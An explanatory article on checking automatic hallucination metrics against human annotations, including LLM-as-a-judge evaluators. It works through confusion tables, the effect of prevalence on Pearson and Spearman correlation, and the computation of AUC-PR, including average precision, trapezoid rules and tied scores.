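# Validating automatic evaluators against human annotations: Pearson correlation and precision-recall AUC

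## How is an automatic hallucination metric checked against human annotators?

A hallucination is text generated by a language model that contradicts its source, is not supported by its source, or is false. Checking for hallucinations by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have built automatic evaluators, also called automatic metrics, which take a piece of text and return a score or a label for hallucination. The simplest evaluators count the words that a text shares with a reference. Others use a model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Many recent ones prompt a second language model to judge the text, an approach called "LLM-as-a-judge".

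An automatic hallucination metric's scores mean little until someone has compared them with human judgement. A validation study makes this comparison and summarises it with an agreement measure, a statistic that relates the metric's scores to human labels. Two especially common measures are Pearson correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Pearson correlation, written r, runs from -1 to 1 and measures how close the relation between scores and labels is to a straight line. AUC-PR measures how well the scores rank texts of one class, usually the hallucinated ones, ahead of the rest. Because both measures depend on the human labels, the way people produce those labels limits what either result can mean.

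### From generated texts to a table of errors

Usually, a model writes texts, people label them, the evaluator scores the same texts, and an agreement measure compares the two sets of judgements. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, took 300 questions from three question-answering datasets and had three small language models answer each one, which gave 900 answers. One annotator labelled every answer as hallucinated or not, first against the dataset's short reference answer and then, if that was not enough to decide, against outside sources. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81. The researchers then ran word-overlap metrics, an NLI model and seven LLM judges on the same answers and counted the cases where each disagreed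 with the first annotator.

The unit is the piece of text that receives both a human label and a score. Here it is a whole answer, but in other studies it is a sentence, a passage, a turn of conversation or an atomic fact, meaning a single claim that a reader can check on its own. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a smaller unit, the token, which is the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step.

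One of the judges was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Its verdicts on the 300 answers Llama-3-8B wrote compared with the human labels as follows.

| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: not hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: hallucinated | 113 | 21 | 134 |
| Human: not hallucinated | 15 | 151 | 166 |
| Total | 128 | 172 | 300 |

This is a confusion table, which is used to define most of the field's terms. The positive class is the label the judge is meant to detect, here "hallucinated". Its share of all units is the prevalence, π, which is 134 of 300, or 0.45. Precision is the share of flagged units that are positive, 113 of 128, or 0.88. Recall is the share of positive units that the judge flagged, 113 of 134, or 0.84. Neither precision nor recall counts the 151 answers that both the judge and the annotators considered sound.

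The choice of positive class is a convention, but it affects prevalence, precision and recall. With "not hallucinated" as the positive class, the same table gives a prevalence of 0.55, a precision of 0.88 (151 of 172) and a recall of 0.91 (151 of 166). Readers need to know which class a study treated as positive to interpret its precision, its recall or any metric calculated from them.

GPT-5-mini answered only yes or no, but an evaluator that returns a number needs a threshold to turn its scores into decisions. The NLI model in the same study estimated the probability that the reference answer entails the model's answer, and an answer was flagged as hallucinated when that probability fell below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the NLI model flagged 288 of the 300 Llama answers. It missed only one hallucination, but 155 of its flags were wrong, so recall was 0.99 and precision was 0.46.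 With the same scores and a threshold of 0.01, it flagged 164 answers, with a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.62. This second result is optimistic because Valjakka and colleagues chose the threshold that best matched the same human labels used to evaluate the model. AUC-PR avoids the need to choose a threshold by combining precision and recall over every possible one.

Even a perfect procedure fails if the evaluator and the annotator judge different things. Suppose the question is when the Eiffel Tower opened, the reference answer is "1889", and a model replies that the tower opened in 1889 as the entrance to a world's fair. The added detail is true but is not in the reference. An evaluator of faithfulness to the reference flags the reply, while an annotator judging factual correctness accepts it. When GPT-5-mini was prompted to judge faithfulness, it flagged 201 of the Llama answers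 instead of 128. Recall rose to 0.98 and precision fell to 0.65. Removing the elaborations from the answers cut the false-alarm rate under that prompt from 52.9% to 23.2%, which supports the explanation that added details cause false alarms.

### The forms that human labels take

The simplest label is a yes or no for each unit, but many studies ask annotators for more detail. In *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026), language models turned documents into podcast scripts, and ten annotators graded 328 turns of the conversation from 1 (entirely unfaithful to the document) to 5 (faithful). Unlike a binary label, a grade can show that a turn is mostly faithful but includes one unsupported aside.

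Another approach is to count facts, as Jing, Li and colleagues (2023) did in *FAITHSCORE* for models that answer questions about images. Annotators broke the descriptive parts of each answer into atomic facts and marked which ones the image did not support. The researchers then converted the counts into grades: 5 for no false facts, 4 for less than a third, 3 for a third to a half, 2 for more than half and 1 for all. The evaluator under test returned the share of supported facts, a number between 0 and 1. An answer with one false fact out of four therefore gets the same human grade as an answer with one out of twenty, although an evaluator that judged every fact correctly would score them 0.75 and 0.95.

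Labels can also change form between collection and analysis. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) collected sentence grades of 0 (accurate), 0.5 (partly wrong) or 1 (entirely wrong). It merged the two bad grades for a yes-or-no test on sentences, and averaged the grades over each passage for a graded test on passages. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) merged the sentence grades in the same way. It also ran a finer test on 5,488 single facts, which the language model GPT-4o labelled by comparing each one with a Wikipedia biography. Agreement measured on those facts is therefore agreement with GPT-4o, and it reflects agreement with humans only to the extent that GPT-4o's labels match human labels.

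The rule that turns grades into yes or no labels helps set the prevalence. These rules vary even within *TRUE* (2022), which converted 11 existing datasets to one binary format. One dataset, SummEval, contains news summaries that three experts graded from 1 to 5 for consistency with the article, and *TRUE* counts a summary as consistent only if all three gave it a 5. In another, FRANK, three annotators judged each sentence by majority vote, and one inconsistent sentence made the whole summary inconsistent. Dutta and colleagues, who needed binary labels to train a detector, treated any grade of 4 or more as faithful, so a text graded 4 would be faithful in their study but inconsistent under the rule *TRUE* used for SummEval. Across the 11 datasets in *TRUE*, the share of consistent texts ranges from 10.2% to 81.6%.

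### Why the form of the label decides the measure

Graded labels have an order and, if one accepts that the steps are about equal, a distance. Correlation can therefore measure whether higher scores go with higher grades, without any threshold. Precision and recall can't be computed for such labels until someone divides the scale in two, but they apply directly to binary labels, as does AUC-PR. Pearson's r can still be computed for binary labels, though a linear relation is a less natural way to describe a label with only two values.

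*TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, uses different measures to validate graded ratings and yes-or-no decisions. Its automatic quality scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with human ratings. For its hallucination detector, where sound and hallucinated claims were unequal in number, it reports precision (0.89), recall, kappa (0.70) and related measures.

Correlation became the usual check because older fields rated output on graded scales. Human raters use 5-point or 100-point scales in machine translation, and 5-point scales are common in summarisation. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes Pearson or Spearman (rank-based) correlation with human judgement as the common way to validate a new metric. It also notes that human judgements in question answering are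 typically binary. Correlation suits the podcast study because its labels are graded. The GPT-4o judge reached an average r of 0.63 with the annotators, against 0.43 for the best word-overlap metric.

The correlation between systems' average metric scores and their average human ratings doesn't show how often a metric is right about a single text, so *TRUE* replaced it with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) also evaluates a metric on individual examples, and there is a further argument for using it when hallucinations are rare. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) argues that modern models hallucinate relatively rarely and that a fact-checker that keeps flagging true claims is useless, so the measure should focus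 on whether flagged claims are really false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also recommends AUC-PR for unbalanced labels.

Rarity is a stronger reason to use AUC-PR for tokens than for whole answers, since a wrong answer may contain only a few bad tokens. In the data of Valjakka and colleagues, 72.3% of the answers to HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, contained a hallucination. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which tests models that read medical images, reports hallucination rates from 44.1% to 76.5% depending on the model, based on labels from an automatic tool. Where hallucinations are the majority, rarity is no longer a reason to use AUC-PR, though a study may still have other good reasons.

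Studies often mix measures within a single comparison. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several evaluators with human labels on dialogue and question-answering data. It uses AUC-PR for evaluators that return a continuous score and weighted F1 for those that return yes or no. Weighted F1 combines precision and recall for each class, then averages the results in proportion to class size. A GPT-4 judge averaged 0.74 in weighted F1, and an evaluator based on generating and answering questions averaged 0.68 in AUC-PR. The gap of 0.06 has no clear meaning, because weighted F1 measures the quality of one fixed set of decisions, while AUC-PR measures the quality of an ordering.

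### Flagging, ranking and comparing systems

What counts as good agreement also depends on how the evaluator will be used. Some evaluators flag individual texts to block or repair. For example, Dutta and colleagues built a detector that inspects each podcast turn as a model writes it and sends suspect turns back for rewriting. Users of such a detector need to know its precision and recall at the chosen threshold, because every false alarm causes a needless rewrite and every miss leaves an error in the script. The detector reached an F1 of 67.3% on unfaithful turns, measured against labels from another language model. The correlation of 0.63 is for the GPT-4o judge, which the researchers used to compare the average faithfulness of several script-writing models.

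Evaluators are also used to rank outputs. A reviewer with time for only fifty answers needs the fifty most doubtful ones listed first, and a program that picks the best of several drafts needs only their order. *BUMP* (2022) tests ranking with pairs of summaries of the same article, one of them unfaithful, and counts how often an evaluator gives the unfaithful one the lower score. Two evaluators built for factual consistency did worse on this test than simple word-overlap metrics, but the order of the evaluators changed under AUROC. This is probably because the summaries in a pair share an article, while AUROC also compares scores across articles, which helps evaluators whose scores are comparable from one article to another. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (2024) tests each metric by correlation, by classification and by how well it ranks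 retrieved items.

The third job, comparing systems, tolerates more noise because errors on single texts partly cancel in an average. *CHI* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) tests a new evaluator of the same name on the 1,600 SummEval summaries, which 16 systems wrote from 100 articles. CHI's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.66 across the 16 system averages but only 0.08 across single summaries. For MiniCheck, an existing evaluator that checks whether the source supports each sentence, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.38. Katwe and colleagues conclude that CHI is suited to choosing between models and MiniCheck to flagging.

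The evidence is better for the second half of that conclusion than for the first. On single summaries, both evaluators were compared with human grades for consistency, the quality closest to hallucination. MiniCheck did far better, even though 81.6% of the summaries had the top grade, which left little variation to detect. The system-level figures instead use an average of human scores for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. Against consistency alone, CHI's correlation across the 16 systems drops to 0.25 and MiniCheck's is 0.35, which reverses their order.

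## What does Pearson correlation measure when the human label is yes or no?

Pearson correlation compares how much two quantities vary together with how much each one varies on its own. For evaluator scores x and human labels y, the formula is

r = cov(x, y) / (s_x × s_y)

The numerator is the covariance. Each text contributes the product of two differences, its score minus the mean score and its label minus the mean label, and the covariance is the average of these products. Texts above the mean on both or below it on both raise the covariance, and texts above the mean on one and below it on the other lower it. The denominator is the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores and the labels spread around their means. Dividing by it removes the units, so r is the same whether an evaluator scores out of 1 or out of 100.

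When the label is yes or no, researchers usually code it as 1 for hallucinated and 0 for not hallucinated. The formula then reduces to

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(π(1 − π))

M₁ is the mean score of the hallucinated texts, M₀ is the mean score of the others, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and π is the prevalence of hallucination. Statisticians call this the point-biserial correlation, but it is just the ordinary Pearson correlation with the labels coded as zeros and ones.

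Dividing the gap between the two classes' mean scores by s expresses it relative to the overall spread of the scores. The last factor, √(π(1 − π)), is the standard deviation of the label. It is largest, at 0.5, when half the texts are hallucinated, and falls to 0.3 at a prevalence of 10% and 0.14 at 2%.

Suppose an evaluator scores ten sentences. The four hallucinated ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the six sound ones get 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0. The means are 0.7 and 0.2, a difference of 0.5. The overall standard deviation is 0.316, and √(0.4 × 0.6) is 0.49, so r is 0.5 / 0.316 × 0.49, or 0.77. The evaluator misorders one pair, scoring a sound sentence at 0.6 and a hallucinated one at 0.4.

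### When the evaluator also answers yes or no

If the evaluator returns only 0 or 1, the same calculation gives the phi coefficient, called the Matthews correlation coefficient in machine learning. M₁ is then the share of hallucinated texts that the evaluator flags, and M₀ is the share of sound texts that it flags.

For GPT-5-mini's verdicts on the Llama answers from Valjakka and colleagues, M₁ is 0.843 and M₀ is 0.090, a gap of 0.753. The standard deviations of the verdicts and the labels are almost the same, so they nearly cancel and r is 0.76. If only 5% of the answers were hallucinated and the two rates stayed the same, r would drop to 0.49, even though the judge would classify each kind of answer as accurately as before.

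Changes in prevalence can complicate comparisons between correlations. *LRP4RAG* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a hallucination detector for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, using yes-or-no labels from GPT-4. The correlation was 0.52 for answers by a small Qwen model and 0.48 for those by a larger one. The researchers explain that the larger model hallucinated less often and that its remaining hallucinations were harder to detect. Either change could lower r, and the correlations alone don't show how much each contributed.

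### How prevalence changes the number

McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, separate the effect of prevalence from the evaluator's ability to tell the classes apart. They use the standardised mean difference, d, which is the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation within the classes. Unlike the overall standard deviation, this one leaves out the spread that the gap itself creates. The link between the two measures is

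r = d / √(d² + 1/(π(1 − π)))

In the ten-sentence example, the standard deviation within the classes is 0.2, so d is 2.5 and the formula again gives 0.77. McGrath and Meyer calculate r for the three values of d that psychologists conventionally call large, medium and small.

| d | r at 50% prevalence | r at 75% | r at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
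| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The formula is symmetric in the two classes, so the figures for 75% also hold for 25%, and those for 98% also hold for 2%. A large separation at 98% gives about the same correlation as a small separation at 50%.

Moderate differences in prevalence have little effect on r. In the data of Valjakka and colleagues, the hallucination rate ranged from 38.0% for Gemma-2-9B to 51.0% for Mistral-7B, and a d of 0.80 would give an r of 0.36 at 38.0% and 0.37 at 51.0%. The effect is larger in *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, where prevalence was 2.5% for commonsense questions and 93% for scientific ones. The same d would give an r of 0.12 for the commonsense questions and 0.20 for the scientific ones.

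Within a single dataset, prevalence is the same for every evaluator, so ranking evaluators by r gives the same order as ranking them by d. But when datasets are merged, r can be higher than it was in any of them separately. McGrath and Meyer describe a study in which two groups of students faked mental illness on a personality questionnaire, and researchers compared each group with the same 432 psychiatric patients. Across eight scales for detecting fakers, the average r was 0.39 for one group and 0.49 for the other. With both groups together it was 0.54, because fakers now made up 10.7% of the sample instead of 5% or 6%. The average d for the combined group was 2.20, between the separate values of 1.98 and 2.39. The same could happen if researchers pooled hallucinations from two models and compared them with one set of sound texts.

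Babchishin and Helmus (2015), in *The influence of base rates on correlations*, measured the effect using the files of 60,415 Canadian offenders. They related each of 109 yes-or-no items to an officer's overall rating of low, moderate or high risk. The share of offenders with a "yes" ranged from 0.2% to 99.7% across the items. r tended to be smaller when that share was further from 50%, and the correlation between that distance and r was -0.81. The corresponding correlation was -0.30 for d and -0.19 for AUROC, which was the least affected of the six measures they compared.

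Two items show how much this can matter. Half the offenders had a previous violent offence, and that item had an r of 0.40 with the risk rating. Only 0.6% had a previous offence against a disabled or infirm victim, and that item had an r of 0.06. Yet the two items had similar values of d (0.87 and 0.82) and AUROC (0.71 and 0.72). Someone who looked only at r would conclude that the second item had almost nothing to do with the rating.

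The figure of -0.81 depends on which items the study included, and many of them had a prevalence far from 50%. The items also describe different facts about offenders, so some rare ones may have had less influence on the rating, as Babchishin and Helmus acknowledge. The study's main contribution is to show that, across a realistic mix of items, prevalence can account for about two-thirds of the variation in r.

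### Why a perfect ranking can score well below 1

Even an evaluator that ranks every hallucinated text above every sound one usually has an r below 1. The maximum r depends on the share of hallucinated texts and the shape of the score distribution. For normally distributed scores, it can be derived in a few steps.

Put the scores on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the best case, there is a cut-off z with all the hallucinated texts above it and all the sound texts below it, so the share of scores above z equals π. Write φ(z) for the height of the normal curve at z. The mean of the scores above the cut-off is φ(z)/π, and the mean of those below it is −φ(z)/(1 − π). The gap between these means is φ(z)/(π(1 − π)). Multiplying by √(π(1 − π)) gives

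maximum r = φ(z) / √(π(1 − π))

At 50% prevalence, z is 0, φ(z) is 0.399, and the maximum r is about 0.80. At 10%, z is 1.28, φ(z) is 0.175, and the maximum is 0.58. Gradstein (1986), in *Maximal Correlation Between Normal and Dichotomous Variables*, argued that researchers should judge an observed correlation against this maximum instead of 1. By that standard, an r of 0.47 at 10% prevalence is 80% of the maximum.

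Gradstein's ceiling applies only when all the scores together follow a normal curve. It therefore doesn't contradict McGrath and Meyer's formula, in which r approaches 1 as d grows, whatever the prevalence. A very large d means that the scores form two tight clusters, one for each class, and their combined distribution is then far from normal.

Barbiero (2024), in *Maximal point-polyserial correlation for non-normal random distributions*, gives the general rule that two variables can reach a correlation of 1 only if their distributions have the same shape, apart from a shift or a stretch. A yes-or-no label has two values, so only a score with two values, split in the same proportions, can correlate perfectly with it. A continuous score can come close to a correlation of 1 if it forms two narrow clusters.

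The correlation ceilings below come from applying the point-biserial formula to evaluators that rank the texts perfectly. Uniform scores are spread evenly over their range. Exponential scores are mostly low, with a long tail of high values, which here indicate hallucination.

| Distribution of scores | 2% hallucinated | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
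| Uniform | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Exponential | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Two values, split like the labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 10% prevalence, two evaluators with the same perfect ranking could therefore have correlations of 0.52 and 0.77. In the exponential row, the maximum correlation also doesn't peak at 50% prevalence. A preprint of Barbiero's paper puts that peak at 0.80, when about a fifth of the texts are hallucinated. Cheng and Liu (2016), in *A short note on the maximal point-biserial correlation under non-normality*, warn against the popular beliefs that the maximum is always below 1 and that it always shrinks as prevalence moves away from 50%.

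Fixed standards for a "good" correlation are therefore hard to defend. Wright (1992), in *Point-biserial Correlations and Item Fits*, criticised a rule from educational testing that the correlation between a test question and the overall score should lie between 0.30 and 0.70. The rule excludes very easy and very hard questions, whose highest possible correlation is low. McGrath and Meyer instead suggest benchmarks that change with prevalence. A large separation corresponds to an r of 0.37 when the classes are equal in size, 0.17 when one class makes up 5% of the sample, and 0.08 when it makes up 1%.

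### Rescaled, extreme and constant scores

Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change r, so scores that bunch together are not a problem in themselves. One detector in *HalluScan* gave most answers a hallucination score between 0.1 and 0.3, and stretching that range to run from 0 to 1 would not change the detector's correlation with the labels. For the same reason, a high r doesn't show that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of hallucination.

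Nonlinear rescaling changes r, even when the ranking of the texts stays the same. Perplexity, one of the baselines used by Hu and colleagues, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so researchers can report the same information on either scale. Suppose multiplying the ten example scores by five gives each sentence's average negative log-probability. The value of r is still 0.77. Converting those values to perplexity stretches the high scores much more than the low ones, and r falls to 0.71.

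A single extreme score can distort r more. If the evaluator gives the top hallucinated sentence a score of 9 instead of 0.9, the ranking stays the same and the gap between the means grows from 0.5 to 2.5. But the overall standard deviation grows by a larger factor, from 0.32 to 2.61, so r falls to 0.47 even though the higher score went to a real hallucination. If a sound sentence's score changes from 0.6 to 9 instead, r drops to -0.17.

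Many evaluators have the opposite problem. Their scores are saturated, meaning nearly all are close to 0 or 1. If every example score above 0.5 becomes 1 and every score below it becomes 0, the two sentences in the wrong order, at 0.6 and 0.4, move to opposite ends of the scale, so r falls to 0.58. If the cutoff is 0.65 instead, the sound sentence at 0.6 drops to 0 and r rises to 0.80. Saturation can therefore raise or lower r, depending on which texts fall on the wrong side of the cutoff.

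If an evaluator gives every text the same score, r is undefined, because the difference between the two groups' mean scores and the standard deviation of the scores are both zero, and the formula divides one by the other. Statistical software typically returns a missing value, which researchers have to handle before they average results over several datasets. If an evaluator gives nearly every text the same score, r is defined but depends heavily on the few texts that score differently. At a threshold of 0.5, the NLI model that Valjakka and colleagues tested flagged all but 12 of the Llama answers. The r between its flags and the labels is 0.15 and depends entirely on those 12 answers.

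### What Spearman's rank correlation repairs

Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks. The lowest score becomes 1, the next lowest becomes 2, and so on. Rescaling the scores along a rising curve doesn't change their ranks, so it doesn't change the correlation, and an extreme score is only one rank above the next highest. In the ten-sentence example, Spearman's correlation is 0.78, and it stays there after the conversion to perplexity and after the top hallucinated sentence gets a score of 9. When the sound sentence gets the 9 instead, Spearman's correlation falls to 0.57, while Pearson's r becomes negative.

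Ranking the labels, however, still leaves them with only two values. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) notes that Spearman's correlation is unambiguously defined only when there are no ties. Yes-or-no labels consist almost entirely of ties, and the usual solution is to give tied items their average rank. All the hallucinated texts then share one rank and all the sound texts share another.

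The calculation is therefore a point-biserial correlation with evenly spread scores, and its ceiling is the one in the uniform row of the table: 0.87 at 50% prevalence, 0.52 at 10% and 0.24 at 2%. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R² via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (2019) shows that, for a binary label and a continuous score, Spearman's correlation is a linear function of AUROC whose terms depend on prevalence. With average ranks for the labels, no tied scores and a large sample, the relation is

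Spearman's correlation = √3 × (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(π(1 − π))

An evaluator with an AUROC of 0.90 would have a Spearman correlation of 0.69 at 50% prevalence, 0.42 at 10% and 0.19 at 2%. Prevalence also affects Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. In Babchishin and Helmus's data, the correlation between tau and distance from 50% prevalence was -0.80, almost the same as for Pearson's r. So Spearman's correlation solves the problems with rescaling and outliers, but prevalence affects it as much as it affects Pearson's r.

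### The case for using r anyway

Pearson correlation is practical because it uses all the scores without a threshold and doesn't require researchers to choose a positive class. Swapping the codes for "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated" changes only the sign of r. A study that collects both 1-to-5 ratings and yes-or-no decisions can also report the same statistic for both, although the two correlations will have different maximum possible values.

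McGrath and Meyer also defend r's sensitivity to prevalence. They argue that a measure of practical usefulness should reflect how hard rare events are to predict. If an evaluator has a d of 0.80 and normally distributed scores within each class, a threshold one standard deviation above the mean score of the sound texts flags 42% of the hallucinated texts and 16% of the sound ones. When half the texts are hallucinated, 73% of the flags are correct. When only 2% are hallucinated, 5% of the flags are correct. r also falls, from 0.37 to 0.11, while d stays at 0.80.

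The argument works less well when hallucinations are very common. At a prevalence of 93%, the rate for scientific questions in *HalluScan*, the same threshold gives a precision of 97%, but r is only 0.20. The correlation is low because sound texts are the rare class and the evaluator identifies them poorly. This weakness may matter little to someone who wants to find hallucinations.

Babchishin and Helmus object that prevalence is sometimes arbitrary, which makes a measure that depends on it hard to compare across studies. This is a serious concern for hallucination benchmarks, where the prevalence of hallucinations depends partly on the rule that turns grades into yes-or-no labels and on which texts the researchers included. A low r may then reflect how the test set was built more than how difficult the task is.

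McGrath and Meyer propose calculating r for the prevalence expected in real use. Suppose an evaluator has an r of 0.60 on a test set with equal numbers of hallucinated and sound texts. Solving their formula for d gives 1.5. With that d, the expected r is 0.41 where 10% of texts are hallucinated and 0.31 where 5% are. The conversion assumes that scores vary equally within the two classes and that hallucinations in the test set are as easy to detect as those in real use.

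## How is the area under the precision-recall curve computed?

AUC-PR depends only on the order in which an evaluator ranks the texts. Stretching the high scores without changing the order can change Pearson's r but not AUC-PR. Researchers compute AUC-PR by turning the ranking into a precision-recall curve and measuring the area under it. They can measure the area using several rules, and the choice of rule can change which evaluator gets the highest AUC-PR.

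### From a ranked list to a curve

Suppose an evaluator gives ten sentences hallucination scores, and human annotators consider three of them hallucinated. When the ten are sorted from highest score to lowest, the hallucinated ones rank 1st, 3rd and 6th. A strict threshold flags only the top sentence. Lowering the threshold one sentence at a time gives a precision and a recall at each rank.

| Rank | Human label | Hallucinated sentences flagged so far | Precision | Recall |
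|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hallucinated | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Sound | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Hallucinated | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Sound | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | Sound | 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 6 | Hallucinated | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | Sound | 3 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 8 | Sound | 3 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 9 | Sound | 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | Sound | 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The precision-recall curve plots these ten points, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. It has a sawtooth shape. Each sound sentence lowers precision without changing recall, so the curve drops straight down. Each hallucinated sentence raises recall and also raises precision, unless precision is already 1. At the last rank the evaluator has flagged every sentence, so precision equals the prevalence, here 0.30.

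The usual way to measure the area is average precision (AP), the mean of the precision values at the rank of each positive text, as *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) defines it. In the example,

AP = (1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72

AP is an area because it sums one rectangle for each hallucinated sentence. The rectangle's width is the gain in recall, here a third, and its height is the precision at that sentence's rank. Sound sentences add no rectangles, but each one lowers the precision at every hallucinated sentence ranked below it.

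*Area under the Precision-Recall Curve* (Boyd, Eng and Page, 2013) gives a more intuitive interpretation of the area. AUC-PR is the expected precision among flagged texts when the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen hallucinated text.

### Choosing the positive class

The same ranking gives a different result if the positive class is "factual". The most factual sentence should now come first, so the list has to be reversed. The seven sound sentences then have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, and

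AP = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5/6 + 6/7 + 7/9) / 7 = 0.92

The evaluator, its scores and the human labels are the same as before. The result rose from 0.72 to 0.92 mainly because sound sentences are more common, which makes high precision easier to reach. Even a random ranking would be expected to score higher when the larger class is the positive one. But AUROC is 0.81 for either choice, because 17 of the 21 pairs of one hallucinated and one sound sentence are in the right order whichever end of the list comes first.

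Researchers can get a third number by mistake if they make "factual" the positive class but forget to reverse the scores. The factual sentences then have ranks 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and AP is 0.59. That figure doesn't look obviously wrong, but it comes from ranking the sentences in the reverse of the intended order.

A paper that reports AUC-PR therefore has to name its positive class and say which end of the score scale indicates it. In *average_precision_score*, a function in the widely used Python machine learning library scikit-learn, the positive class is by default whichever one the researcher coded as 1. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pr_auc*, part of a toolkit for estimating the uncertainty of language models, has the same default. Two studies could therefore run the same code on the same data and get 0.72 and 0.92 because they coded different classes as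 1.

### Why straight lines between the points are wrong

The main alternative to AP is the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and measures the area beneath them. It is the standard way to compute AUROC, so it is a natural choice for people who know that measure. By convention, the curve starts at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1.

For the ten sentences with "hallucinated" as the positive class, the trapezoid rule gives 0.68, compared with an AP of 0.72. Between recalls of 0.33 and 0.67, for example, precision rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The trapezoid rule uses the average of these two precisions, 0.58, while AP uses the value at the right-hand end, 0.67. When every text has a different score and the curve includes every point, the trapezoid rule never gives a higher value than AP, because precision never falls at the rank of a positive text.

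The area changes if some points are left out. Keeping only the highest precision at each level of recall removes the sawtooth pattern and raises the trapezoid area in the example to 0.81. Boyd and colleagues call this version the upper trapezoid and the version with all the points the lower trapezoid.

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, explain why joining widely spaced points with straight lines is a mistake. In their example, which has 20 positive and 2,000 negative texts, a classifier flags 5 positives and 5 negatives at one threshold, and 10 positives and 30 negatives at the next. To get a result in between, a user could flip a weighted coin to choose which threshold to apply. On average, each extra positive flagged would then bring five more negatives. Precision is the number of positives flagged divided by the total flagged, so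 it falls along a curve.

| Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Recall | Actual precision | Precision on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.350 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

At a recall of 0.35, the straight line gives a precision of 0.400, but a user who mixes the two thresholds can expect at most 0.318. ROC curves don't have this problem because each axis is a count divided by a fixed total, so it changes in proportion to the count.

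The error grows with the distance between the points. Davis and Goadrich consider a dataset of 433 positives and 56,164 negatives and a classifier with only one useful threshold, where recall is 0.02 and precision is 1. A straight line from there to the end of the curve gives an area of 0.50, while their curved interpolation gives 0.031 and AP is also about 0.03. The classifier is useless for the other 98% of positives, so 0.50 greatly overstates its performance.

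With many distinct scores, the choice of rule matters less. Boyd and colleagues drew scores from three known distributions, so they could calculate the true area, and compared eight ways of estimating it over 10,000 simulations. At a prevalence of 10%, most estimates approached the true area as the sample grew. But the area under the best curve obtainable by mixing thresholds stayed too high even with 10,000 examples, probably because it uses the thresholds that happen to work best on the test data. Boyd and colleagues recommend AP, the lower trapezoid, or a version of the curved interpolation that passes through the median precision at each recall. They support the lower trapezoid for continuous scores, where ties are rare.

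### Tied scores

Many hallucination evaluators produce ties, giving several texts the same score. An LLM judge that grades answers from 1 to 5 can return only five scores, and an evaluator that reports the share of supported facts gives 1 to every text in which it finds no error. The order within a group of tied texts is then arbitrary, but average precision (AP) depends on how the texts are ordered.

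Suppose the evaluator in the ten-sentence example gives the same score to the sentences at ranks 2 to 6, two of which are hallucinated. AP is 1.00 if the two hallucinated sentences happen to come first in the group and 0.63 if they come last.

One solution is to treat the group as a single step, since no threshold can separate its members. Both hallucinated sentences in the group then get the precision at the end of the group, 3/6, and AP is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 3, or 0.67. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025), which ranks possible errors in databases of facts, and scikit-learn both use this rule.

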